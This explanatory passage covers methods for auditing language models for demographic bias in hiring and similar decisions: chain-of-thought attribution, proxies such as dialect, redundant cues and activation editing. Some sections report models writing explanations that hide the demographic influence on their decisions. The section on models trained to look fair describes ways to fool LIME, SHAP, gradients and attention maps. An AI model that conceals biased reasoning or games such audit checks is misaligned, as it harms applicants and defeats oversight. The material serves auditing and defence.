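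Multiplying shares can also show an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose the model writes "Emily has no management experience". The name in the CV makes the word "Emily" almost certain, so the name may get most of the credit for the sentence. But the rejection depends on "no management experience", which came from the work history. With the shares from the example, tracing would still give the name 0.42 through this sentence, even if replacing it with "Ryan" changed only the first word. Scoring individual tokens would reduce the problem but take far more computation. A high traced share is therefore a reason for an auditor to run a swap.

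### Scoring each step with AttriCoT

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, allows negative scores. It divides the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences, and fits a formula for each step of the output:

log p(step) ≈ c + Σ_s a_s x_s + Σ_r b_r z_r

Here x_s is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, z_r is defined the same way for earlier step r, and c is a constant. The weights a_s and b_r are the attribution scores. To estimate them, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and records the change in the average log-probability per token of every later step. For a prompt of 10 sentences and an output of 40 steps, it needs 50 altered runs to get the scores for all 40 steps.

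Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on traces from four reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. For each step, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. AttriCoT beat its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, in 19 of 20 comparisons. On one set of maths problems with a Llama-based model, it scored 231, compared with 196 for Thought Anchors and 136 for the best ranking from a language model asked which steps mattered. Some of the lead over Thought Anchors may come from the test, which measures the same kind of change that AttriCoT uses to calculate its scores, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens.

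Models also appear to return to the prompt partway through their reasoning. The prompt's relative importance score was high in the first steps, fell, and rose again in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking a tentative answer against the question, but they haven't confirmed this. If the same happens in hiring tasks, a candidate's name could affect the reasoning more than once.

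AttriCoT's scores are direct effects, measured with the other steps unchanged, and an analyst can't multiply them to get a total effect. The name's score for a sentence is the change in that sentence's log-probability, while the sentence's score for the answer comes from deleting the sentence. But when a name makes a sentence less likely, the model writes a different sentence rather than leaving a gap, and the new sentence may have its own effect on the answer.

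### Tracing across a conversation

The same problem arises when an assistant summarises a document early in a conversation and relies on the summary later. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse. The original source receives little attribution because a later message contains its content.

In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim depends on an earlier message in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's stated health reason and a booking record it had found using the customer's ID. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the message just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance.

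Tokengeist applies an attribution method to the claim and selects up to three earlier messages. If the assistant wrote one of them, Tokengeist runs the method again on that message. If one of them is a tool result, such as the output of a database search, Tokengeist goes back to the request that called the tool. It stops at messages from the user or the developer, or after eight levels.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 passages from two datasets of conversations. On the harder dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B and average attention weights as the base method, ordinary attribution found 16% of the original sources and Tokengeist found 88.5%. Recursion helped with every base method and model they tested.

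Language models produced the correct answers in this benchmark, and people checked a sample. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reasonable account of where the information came from, which may differ from what influenced the model. In the main tests on the harder dataset, a small open model supplied the attention weights for conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. This makes the method usable with closed models, but the weights show how the small model processes the conversation, not how GPT-4.1 produced it. Tokengeist still scored highest when the small models attributed text they had written themselves.

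For a recruitment assistant, Tokengeist could show that a ranking in the tenth message depended on a summary in the second, and that the summary depended on the CV. It works with whole messages, so the auditor would still have to test whether the name in the CV affected the summary.

### Reasoning that comes after the decision

Some of the trace may have little effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, often well before the end of the trace. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The rest of the trace still contained doubts and rechecks, but the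 answers hardly changed.

The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump and left out the rest of the trace, it kept its answer in 61%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the first version still contained all the correct early reasoning. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of answers changed, so the later text sometimes affected the answer.

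Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models could already answer correctly without a trace. Deciding whether to interview someone may be more like the excluded questions, since a model can answer yes or no straight away. An auditor can check by making the model answer before it writes any reasoning, once with each name. If the gap between the names is as large then as it is after a full trace, the reasoning probably didn't create it.

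### Can a person read the trace for bias?

Looking for stereotypes in the written reasoning would be much easier, but it can fail, as Turpin and colleagues showed in an early demonstration in 2023. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence to ambiguous questions about two people, making either person a slightly more plausible choice. Models could then choose based on a stereotype and justify the choice with the evidence, and they found explanations that hid social bias in this way.

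Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. They asked 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender. One response argued that the older candidate's experience could be valuable, though that candidate had been just as experienced when described as a man.

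A model's explanation can also leave out information that made the model more cautious. When a question described one man as rich and the other as poor, GPT-4o nearly always declined to say which was incompetent, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. Without the wealth information, it often chose one of them. The wealth information had helped make it decline, but its explanations left out this effect.

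Newer models also leave demographic influences out of their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one attribute at a time and looked for attributes that affected decisions but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one response and as acceptable in another.

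Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as mentioning the attribute, so their method can set aside a real effect of that attribute despite the denial. An auditor shouldn't accept the denial without swapping the attribute and checking whether the decision changes.

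Searching for openly biased sentences would also miss many biased answers. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, 2026) gave five models questions about gender stereotypes without enough information to answer them. They labelled 257 reasoning traces by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Traces were logically coherent about as often when the answer was biased as when it was correct. Some biased answers followed openly biased statements, but others came with traces that contradicted the answer or changed the question. The only behaviour linked to correct answers was stating that there wasn't enough information.

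A reasoning trace that contains "women are better suited to nursing" is good reason to investigate, but the absence of any mention of gender is only weak evidence that gender had no effect.

### Training that rewards a clean explanation

Training can make these omissions more common. Developers often train a language model to give responses people would prefer, using scores from a reward model. The reward model receives only the text, so a biased answer can score higher with an innocent explanation than with an honest one.

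Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B to fill in pronouns in sentences such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products". They instructed the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To check whether it had, they replaced the profession with a neutral term such as "person" and ran the model again. They called an explanation unfaithful if the original answer was stereotypical, the explanation didn't include the profession as a reason, and the answer changed when the profession was replaced.

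They then trained the model to prefer responses that a reward model had scored highly. In some versions, they first gave the reward model the result of the swap. If removing the profession had changed the answer, a program added a sentence to the response admitting that the reasoning had used a stereotype. One version did this after any change, and another only when the answer changed from stereotypical to non-stereotypical. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations.

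| Training | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission after any change | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Admission after a change from the stereotype | 7.4% | 12.3% |

The improvement comes partly from more honest explanations, but the models trained with the admission also relied less on the profession, which left fewer stereotypical answers to explain. The admission helped less in a second task, where the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and told the model not to use it. With the larger reward model, the unfaithful share was 27.2% after ordinary training, 28.3% with one kind of admission and 23.6% with the other.

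To use the method, a developer must know which feature to protect and be able to write a realistic version of the prompt without that feature. The method also compares single responses, so some changes it counts as evidence of a stereotype may be random.

### Swapping the term and sampling new traces

The most direct test is to swap the demographic term, let the model reason again from the start, and compare the final answers. Because a reasoning model can reach different answers from the same prompt, the auditor needs to generate many new reasoning traces for each version and compare how often each answer appears. This test works even if the company that runs the model hides its reasoning.

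The result is the total effect of the term, including everything it changed in the trace. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that causal analysis divides a total effect into the natural direct effect, which bypasses an intermediate step, and the natural indirect effect, which passes through it. Here the intermediate step is the trace. Attribution scores for the answer, and swaps that keep the old trace, hold the reasoning fixed, so they measure only the direct effect.

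The auditor can see the difference most easily by also putting the traces written for one name after the prompt with the other name. The table gives invented percentages of "Yes" answers when the model is asked whether to interview an applicant.

| Name in the prompt | Traces written for Emily | Traces written for Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 40% | 52% |
| Ryan | 43% | 55% |

The total effect of changing Emily to Ryan is 15 percentage points, from 40% to 55%. With Emily's traces held fixed, changing the name adds only 3 points. The other 12 come from the different reasoning the model wrote for Ryan. An auditor who tested the name change only with the traces held fixed would have missed most of the bias.

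The total effect is what matters to an applicant, but the split is useful to an engineer, who would know in this case to look for the cause in the reasoning. The names and pronouns in the transplanted traces have to match the new prompt, or the model may react to the contradiction.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used transplants of this kind to study hints. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They put longer and longer pieces of that trace under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the piece grew, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small decisions, including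 whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

If names work in the same way, no single sentence in the trace will score high, and methods that keep only the strongest links may discard much of the influence. Macar and colleagues therefore studied CV screening by grouping similar sentences from thousands of traces. They gave Qwen3-8B the same CVs with different names and measured how each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Engineers can compare how often such sentences appear for each name to see how the bias enters the reasoning, even when no trace mentions race or gender.

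Smaller effects take more traces to detect. The auditor needs about 90 traces for each name for the 15-point gap in the table to reach twice its standard error. A gap of 3.7 points, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, would take up to about 1,500 for each version of a single application. They instead sampled one response for each version of 2,500 applications, which is a better use of the same computation for finding out whether the model is biased overall. The auditor has to sample a single application repeatedly to find out whether that applicant's name affected the decision.

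## Demographic dependence that token scores miss

A model can treat people differently by race or gender even when every demographic term in its input has an attribution score near zero. The auditor's list of demographic terms may omit words the model relies on, or two cues may hide each other's effects. A developer may have trained the model to look fair under testing. The model may also combine many weak hints about a person, none of which would stand out on an attribution map. In some of these cases, swapping the listed terms also fails to reveal the difference in treatment.

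### Proxies

Dialect is a well-studied example. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave twelve language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked them to judge the writer. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race.

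For paired texts, the researchers measured how strongly a model associated a word x, such as "lazy", with the dialect:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ_i log [ P(x | a_i) / P(x | s_i) ]

where a_i is a text in African American English, s_i is its translation, and n is the number of pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first text and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

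The older models associated the dialect most strongly with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans directly, the models' descriptions were much more positive. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback.

The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, the models imposed the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard American English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both very old models, account for three quarters of the conditions behind the conviction figures. But the gap in convictions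 appeared in every model tested.

An audit based on a list of demographic terms would have nothing to score in these texts, and a full attribution map might also miss the dialect's effect. Suppose a statement contains 20 small marks of the dialect, such as "ain't" or "feelin", and each adds 0.05 to the logit of "convicted" minus the logit of "acquitted". Together they add 1.0, which multiplies the odds of conviction by about 2.7. But a single unrelated token with a score of 0.1 would rank above each of them, and a dropped "is" leaves no token to score. Hofmann and colleagues found that each of the eight dialect features they tested evoked stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features evoked stronger ones.

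Later models have the same bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. When rating each tweet separately, all three generally gave the standard version higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The average gap for "articulation" was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the gaps, a moderate effect.

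Showing both tweets in one prompt generally made the bias worse, increasing DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by 52% on average. An employer whose system ranks applicants against one another should therefore test it that way, because scoring applicants one at a time may understate the bias. Attempts to fix the bias should also be tested with side-by-side ratings. Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings reduced the effect for half of the twelve traits when it rated tweets separately, but the effect grew for eight traits when it rated them side by side.

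*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports similar bias in German. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating dialect text with "uneducated", where 0 means no bias and 1 a perfect association. Naming the dialect amplified the bias more than using it did. Kondapally and colleagues also found that a dialect label often increased bias in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann's results. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Hofmann's direct prompts named a racial group, while the prompts in these studies named a way of speaking. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and given less thought to dialect.

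Stated identity and dialect can push a model in opposite directions. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B on 2,219 prompts about topics such as religion and politics. Saying "I'm Black Male" raised the rate of refusals, while a request in African American English brought it close to zero. The dialect requests also got less sanitised answers. However, they opened with "Yo" and asked for help, and the standard control did neither, so the prompts differed in more than dialect. Still, testing only the stated identity would have revealed little about how these models respond to the dialect.

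All the models in these dialect studies are at least a year old. The tests are easy to repeat on newer models because they need only text output or log-probabilities.

#### Withholding the attribute

Hiding the protected attribute from the model is only a partial remedy. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for people whom a separate statistical model had turned down for things such as loans, promotions or law school places. The statistical model had never used protected attributes, but the language models received each person's profile with those attributes disclosed, withheld or swapped. The study therefore tests only how language models explain decisions made by another model.

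Withholding protected attributes worked when the label itself caused the difference. When race was disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a note that protected attributes had played no part in the decision for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut their rate to 10%, and withholding the attributes removed nearly all such notes. The notes took up space that could have gone to explaining the decision.

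Other differences remained after the attributes were removed. Mistral Large correctly described whether a factor had helped or hurt the student 92% of the time for students in good health and 83% for those in poor health, though it didn't have the health rating. GPT-4o-mini stated 84.2% of women's details correctly when gender was hidden, compared with 95.6% when it was disclosed. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gaps in accuracy between groups, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

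#### Testing a proxy

The best way to check a suspected proxy is to swap it as if it were a demographic term. For dialect, this means rewriting the whole text, preferably with help from someone who speaks the dialect. The control paraphrase, which stays in the original dialect, then has to change far more tokens than it would for a name swap.

A college should be replaced with one of similar standing. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared Howard University with Georgetown, both in Washington, and Morehouse College with Emory University, both in Atlanta. The first college in each pair is historically Black and the second has mostly white students. Even these pairs may differ in prestige or academic focus, which is a good reason to use several pairs.

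### Redundant cues

Suppose a model rates CVs out of 10 and would give a particular CV a 7 if nothing in it indicated the applicant's gender. Including either her first name, Emily, or her degree from a women's college lowers the score to 6. Including both also gives a 6, because either is enough for the model to treat the applicant as a woman.

| Cues in the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7 |
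| Name only | 6 |
| College only | 6 |
| Both | 6 |

The real CV contains both cues, the name and the college, and scores 6. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 6, so occlusion assigns each an attribution of zero. Removing both raises the score to 7.

Shapley values do detect the penalty, but they divide it. Whichever cue arrives first lowers the score by 1, and the second adds nothing, so each cue gets

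½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5

With five redundant cues, each would get −0.2. An auditor who investigated only words with scores above 0.3 in magnitude would dismiss all five, even though the applicant still loses a full point.

The name swap has the same weakness as occlusion here. Changing "Emily" to "Ryan" leaves the college on the CV, and if the model still treats the applicant as a woman, the score stays at 6 and the model passes the most common bias test. Deleting names from every CV, as some employers do, would not help this applicant either.

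As with the earlier pair of redundant cues, the auditor first removes or replaces every suspected cue at once. If the score changes, the auditor starts from the stripped CV and restores one cue at a time. With five cues, this takes seven runs: the original, the stripped version, and five versions with one cue each. Testing every combination would take 32 runs. The shorter test can miss a penalty that appears only when two particular cues occur together, so if the stripped CV scores differently but no single cue accounts for the change, the auditor can try restoring cues in pairs next.

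Real cues are rarely this redundant. In the CV experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap in salary wherever the researchers could detect an effect from them, and gender-coded wording accounted for the rest. An auditor who tested only one of these two sets of cues would have found a real effect but badly underestimated the gap.

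Removing cues as a group can still miss demographic dependence if the list omits a cue. If the CV also mentions captaining a netball team, removing the name and the college may not change the prediction. Testing many CVs helps, because few will contain the same overlooked cue. Deleting a degree also removes a qualification, so the auditor should replace the women's college with a comparable coeducational one instead.

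### Models trained to look fair

The problems so far can arise by accident. A developer who knows how auditors work can also build a model that discriminates in use and looks harmless under attribution. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed a simple way to do this. The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on tend to look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell them apart and wrapped it around two classifiers:

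e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier and ψ is a classifier that ignores the protected attribute. Decisions about real applicants come from f, while most of the outputs the attribution method analyzes come from ψ.

They tried this on three datasets about crime and credit. One covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the biased classifier labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. In LIME's explanation for one defendant, race had a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 after it, while an irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. With one irrelevant feature as the decoy, LIME ranked it first for 91% to 100% of test records, depending on the dataset, and SHAP for 84% to 100%.

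The attack on SHAP was somewhat less effective. With two decoys, it removed race from first place in only about 70% of cases. The version built against SHAP also matched the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real records, while the version built against LIME matched it on all of them. Both attacks failed when the detector couldn't distinguish altered records from real ones.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) instead modified an already trained model. Many popular attribution methods then failed to reveal its use of a sensitive feature, though its accuracy changed little.

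Developers can also manipulate gradients, because two models can have almost identical outputs but very different gradients. Suppose a developer adds 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a model's score, where x is a number in the embedding of a harmless word. The score never changes by more than 0.001, but the gradient for x can reach 10, enough to push "Emily" far down the token ranking. Integrated gradients would average out most of this effect if it took enough steps. However, the points along its path aren't real inputs, so a model could behave differently there too.

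Earlier critics of attention altered the weights after training, so one could object that no model would produce such weights itself. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) instead changes how text models are trained, so that the models themselves use the misleading weights. In one of its settings, people found the deceptive maps more believable as explanations. Attention maps can also become less useful without any intent to deceive, as happened in the hate-speech models trained with an attribution penalty.

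Slack and colleagues tested only tabular data, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well the same trick would work in language models. It still seems feasible, because a model could easily recognise a CV with half its words missing, and occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all depend on prompts like that. Deletion tests do too, so they couldn't be trusted to expose the trick.

The bias has no effect unless it operates on real applications, which makes it difficult for the developer to hide. Realistic swaps are therefore a much stronger check than deletion, because a well-edited CV looks like any other. Mixing the test CVs with ordinary ones makes them even harder to identify. Outcomes for real applicants are stronger evidence still, and a count of high-risk labels by race would have exposed the Florida classifier immediately.

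An auditor can also test the explanation by using it to predict decisions on real records. In the Florida example, the formula with zero weight on race would predict these decisions poorly, because race determined every one of them.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for what the model has inferred about a person, regardless of which words led to the inference. Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring after finding that the usual tests were too simple to trigger the bias.

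Researchers gave models CVs that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This instruction worked in the simple version of the test, where the four open models had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

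All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description, a possible cause, left gaps of similar size. Asking for written reasoning before the decision eliminated the gap in one setting, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even where a gap remained.

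An auditor therefore has to test the exact prompt the employer uses. Attribution scores and clean results from a bare prompt don't carry over to it.

#### Editing the activations

As a model reads text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that differed between groups, and then removed the difference:

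1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group in each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction, u.
3. Measure where each group's average falls along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation to b along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

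The last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is the original activation and v · u is its position along the direction. If white applicants average 3.0 and Black applicants 1.0, then b is 2.0. A CV at 2.7 and another at 0.9 both move to 2.0, so the next layer can't use that difference between them.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from short synthetic texts that openly signalled race and gender, but the edit also worked on anonymised CVs whose only racial cue was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models had favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The result suggests that at least part of that preference came from inferred race rather than the college's prestige, because the edit targeted race and gender.

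The edit is therefore useful for detection as well as repair. If a CV contains no demographic terms, and moving its activations to the midpoint changes the decision, the model was probably using something related to race or gender. Finding information about race or gender in the activations would be weaker evidence, because a model can represent information without using it.

The edit modestly lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Setting the direction to zero, a cruder approach, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Employers who use a closed model can't make the edit.

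#### Bias and recognition

Removing everything a model knows about race or gender would damage legitimate uses, such as translating a pronoun correctly. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could remove bias from Gemma-2-9B without removing its ability to recognise demographic signals. They switched off selected features found with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features that people can often interpret.

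In one task, the model matched names to racial groups with up to 95% accuracy. In another, it assigned racial groups to professions, and the researchers counted any departure from an even split as bias. They used an attribution method to find the features that most affected the name task and switched them off. Bias in the profession task fell by 34.2%, and accuracy in the name task fell by 2.1%. The same approach for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition.

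So recognition and stereotyping are at least partly separate in this model, though about two thirds of the racial bias remained. The average also doesn't show that bias rose for janitors and carpenters, even as it fell for engineers and developers.

The method did much worse on education, where error was the gap between the model's guesses about each profession's qualifications and US labour statistics. Switching off the features with the highest attribution scores increased the error by 75.5%, because the model began answering "Bachelor's degree" for nearly every profession. Switching off the features that correlated most closely with the labels reduced the error by about 31%. A developer who applied one repair to every attribute could easily make some biases worse, so each attribute needs its own test before and after the repair.

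The features with the highest attribution scores also responded mainly to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to explicit demographic words. This fits the dialect results in suggesting that a text's style may partly drive a stereotype, and a list of demographic terms would not include style.

### Unequal results without using the attribute

Even a perfect test of whether a model uses gender can miss a large gap in outcomes between men and women. Suppose a model invites applicants to interview if they have five years of unbroken experience and ignores everything else. If 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants meet this condition, men are a third more likely to get an interview. Changing a name or pronoun has no effect, and attribution correctly gives those words a score of zero.

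Van den Bulck and colleagues found a real case of this kind in the explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Saudi employees. One to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour every time, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. This was true of 53% of the women and 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o-mini correctly described the effect of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

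The same error affected younger employees. When the researchers presented them as older, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Accuracy was around 68% for employees who really were older. Younger employees had less experience, and the model seems to have made the same mistake about anyone with little experience.

A swap can't detect this because it holds constant the differences in experience that produce the gap. For each real applicant, the auditor needs to know the person's group, what the model decided and, where possible, what the right decision was. The auditor can then compare how often each group gets a favourable decision and how often the model is wrong about each group.

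A gap in these figures doesn't by itself show that the model is unfair. Requiring five years of experience may be essential for the job, or it may just be the employer's habit and mostly exclude people who took time off to raise children. Van den Bulck and colleagues similarly argue that differences caused by a person's circumstances can be legitimate, while those caused by the label alone generally are not.

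Equal results don't prove that the model ignores the attribute, either. In the emergency-care study described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.1's overall ratings for men and women looked similar, and the bias appeared only in matched pairs.

An auditor also needs enough people in each group. If about half of all applicants get an interview, a gap of 5 percentage points reaches twice its standard error when each group has roughly 800 people. Measuring the gap for Black women separately therefore takes about 800 Black women. Many employers don't record race, and guessing it from first names would put some people in the wrong group, which tends to make a real gap look smaller.
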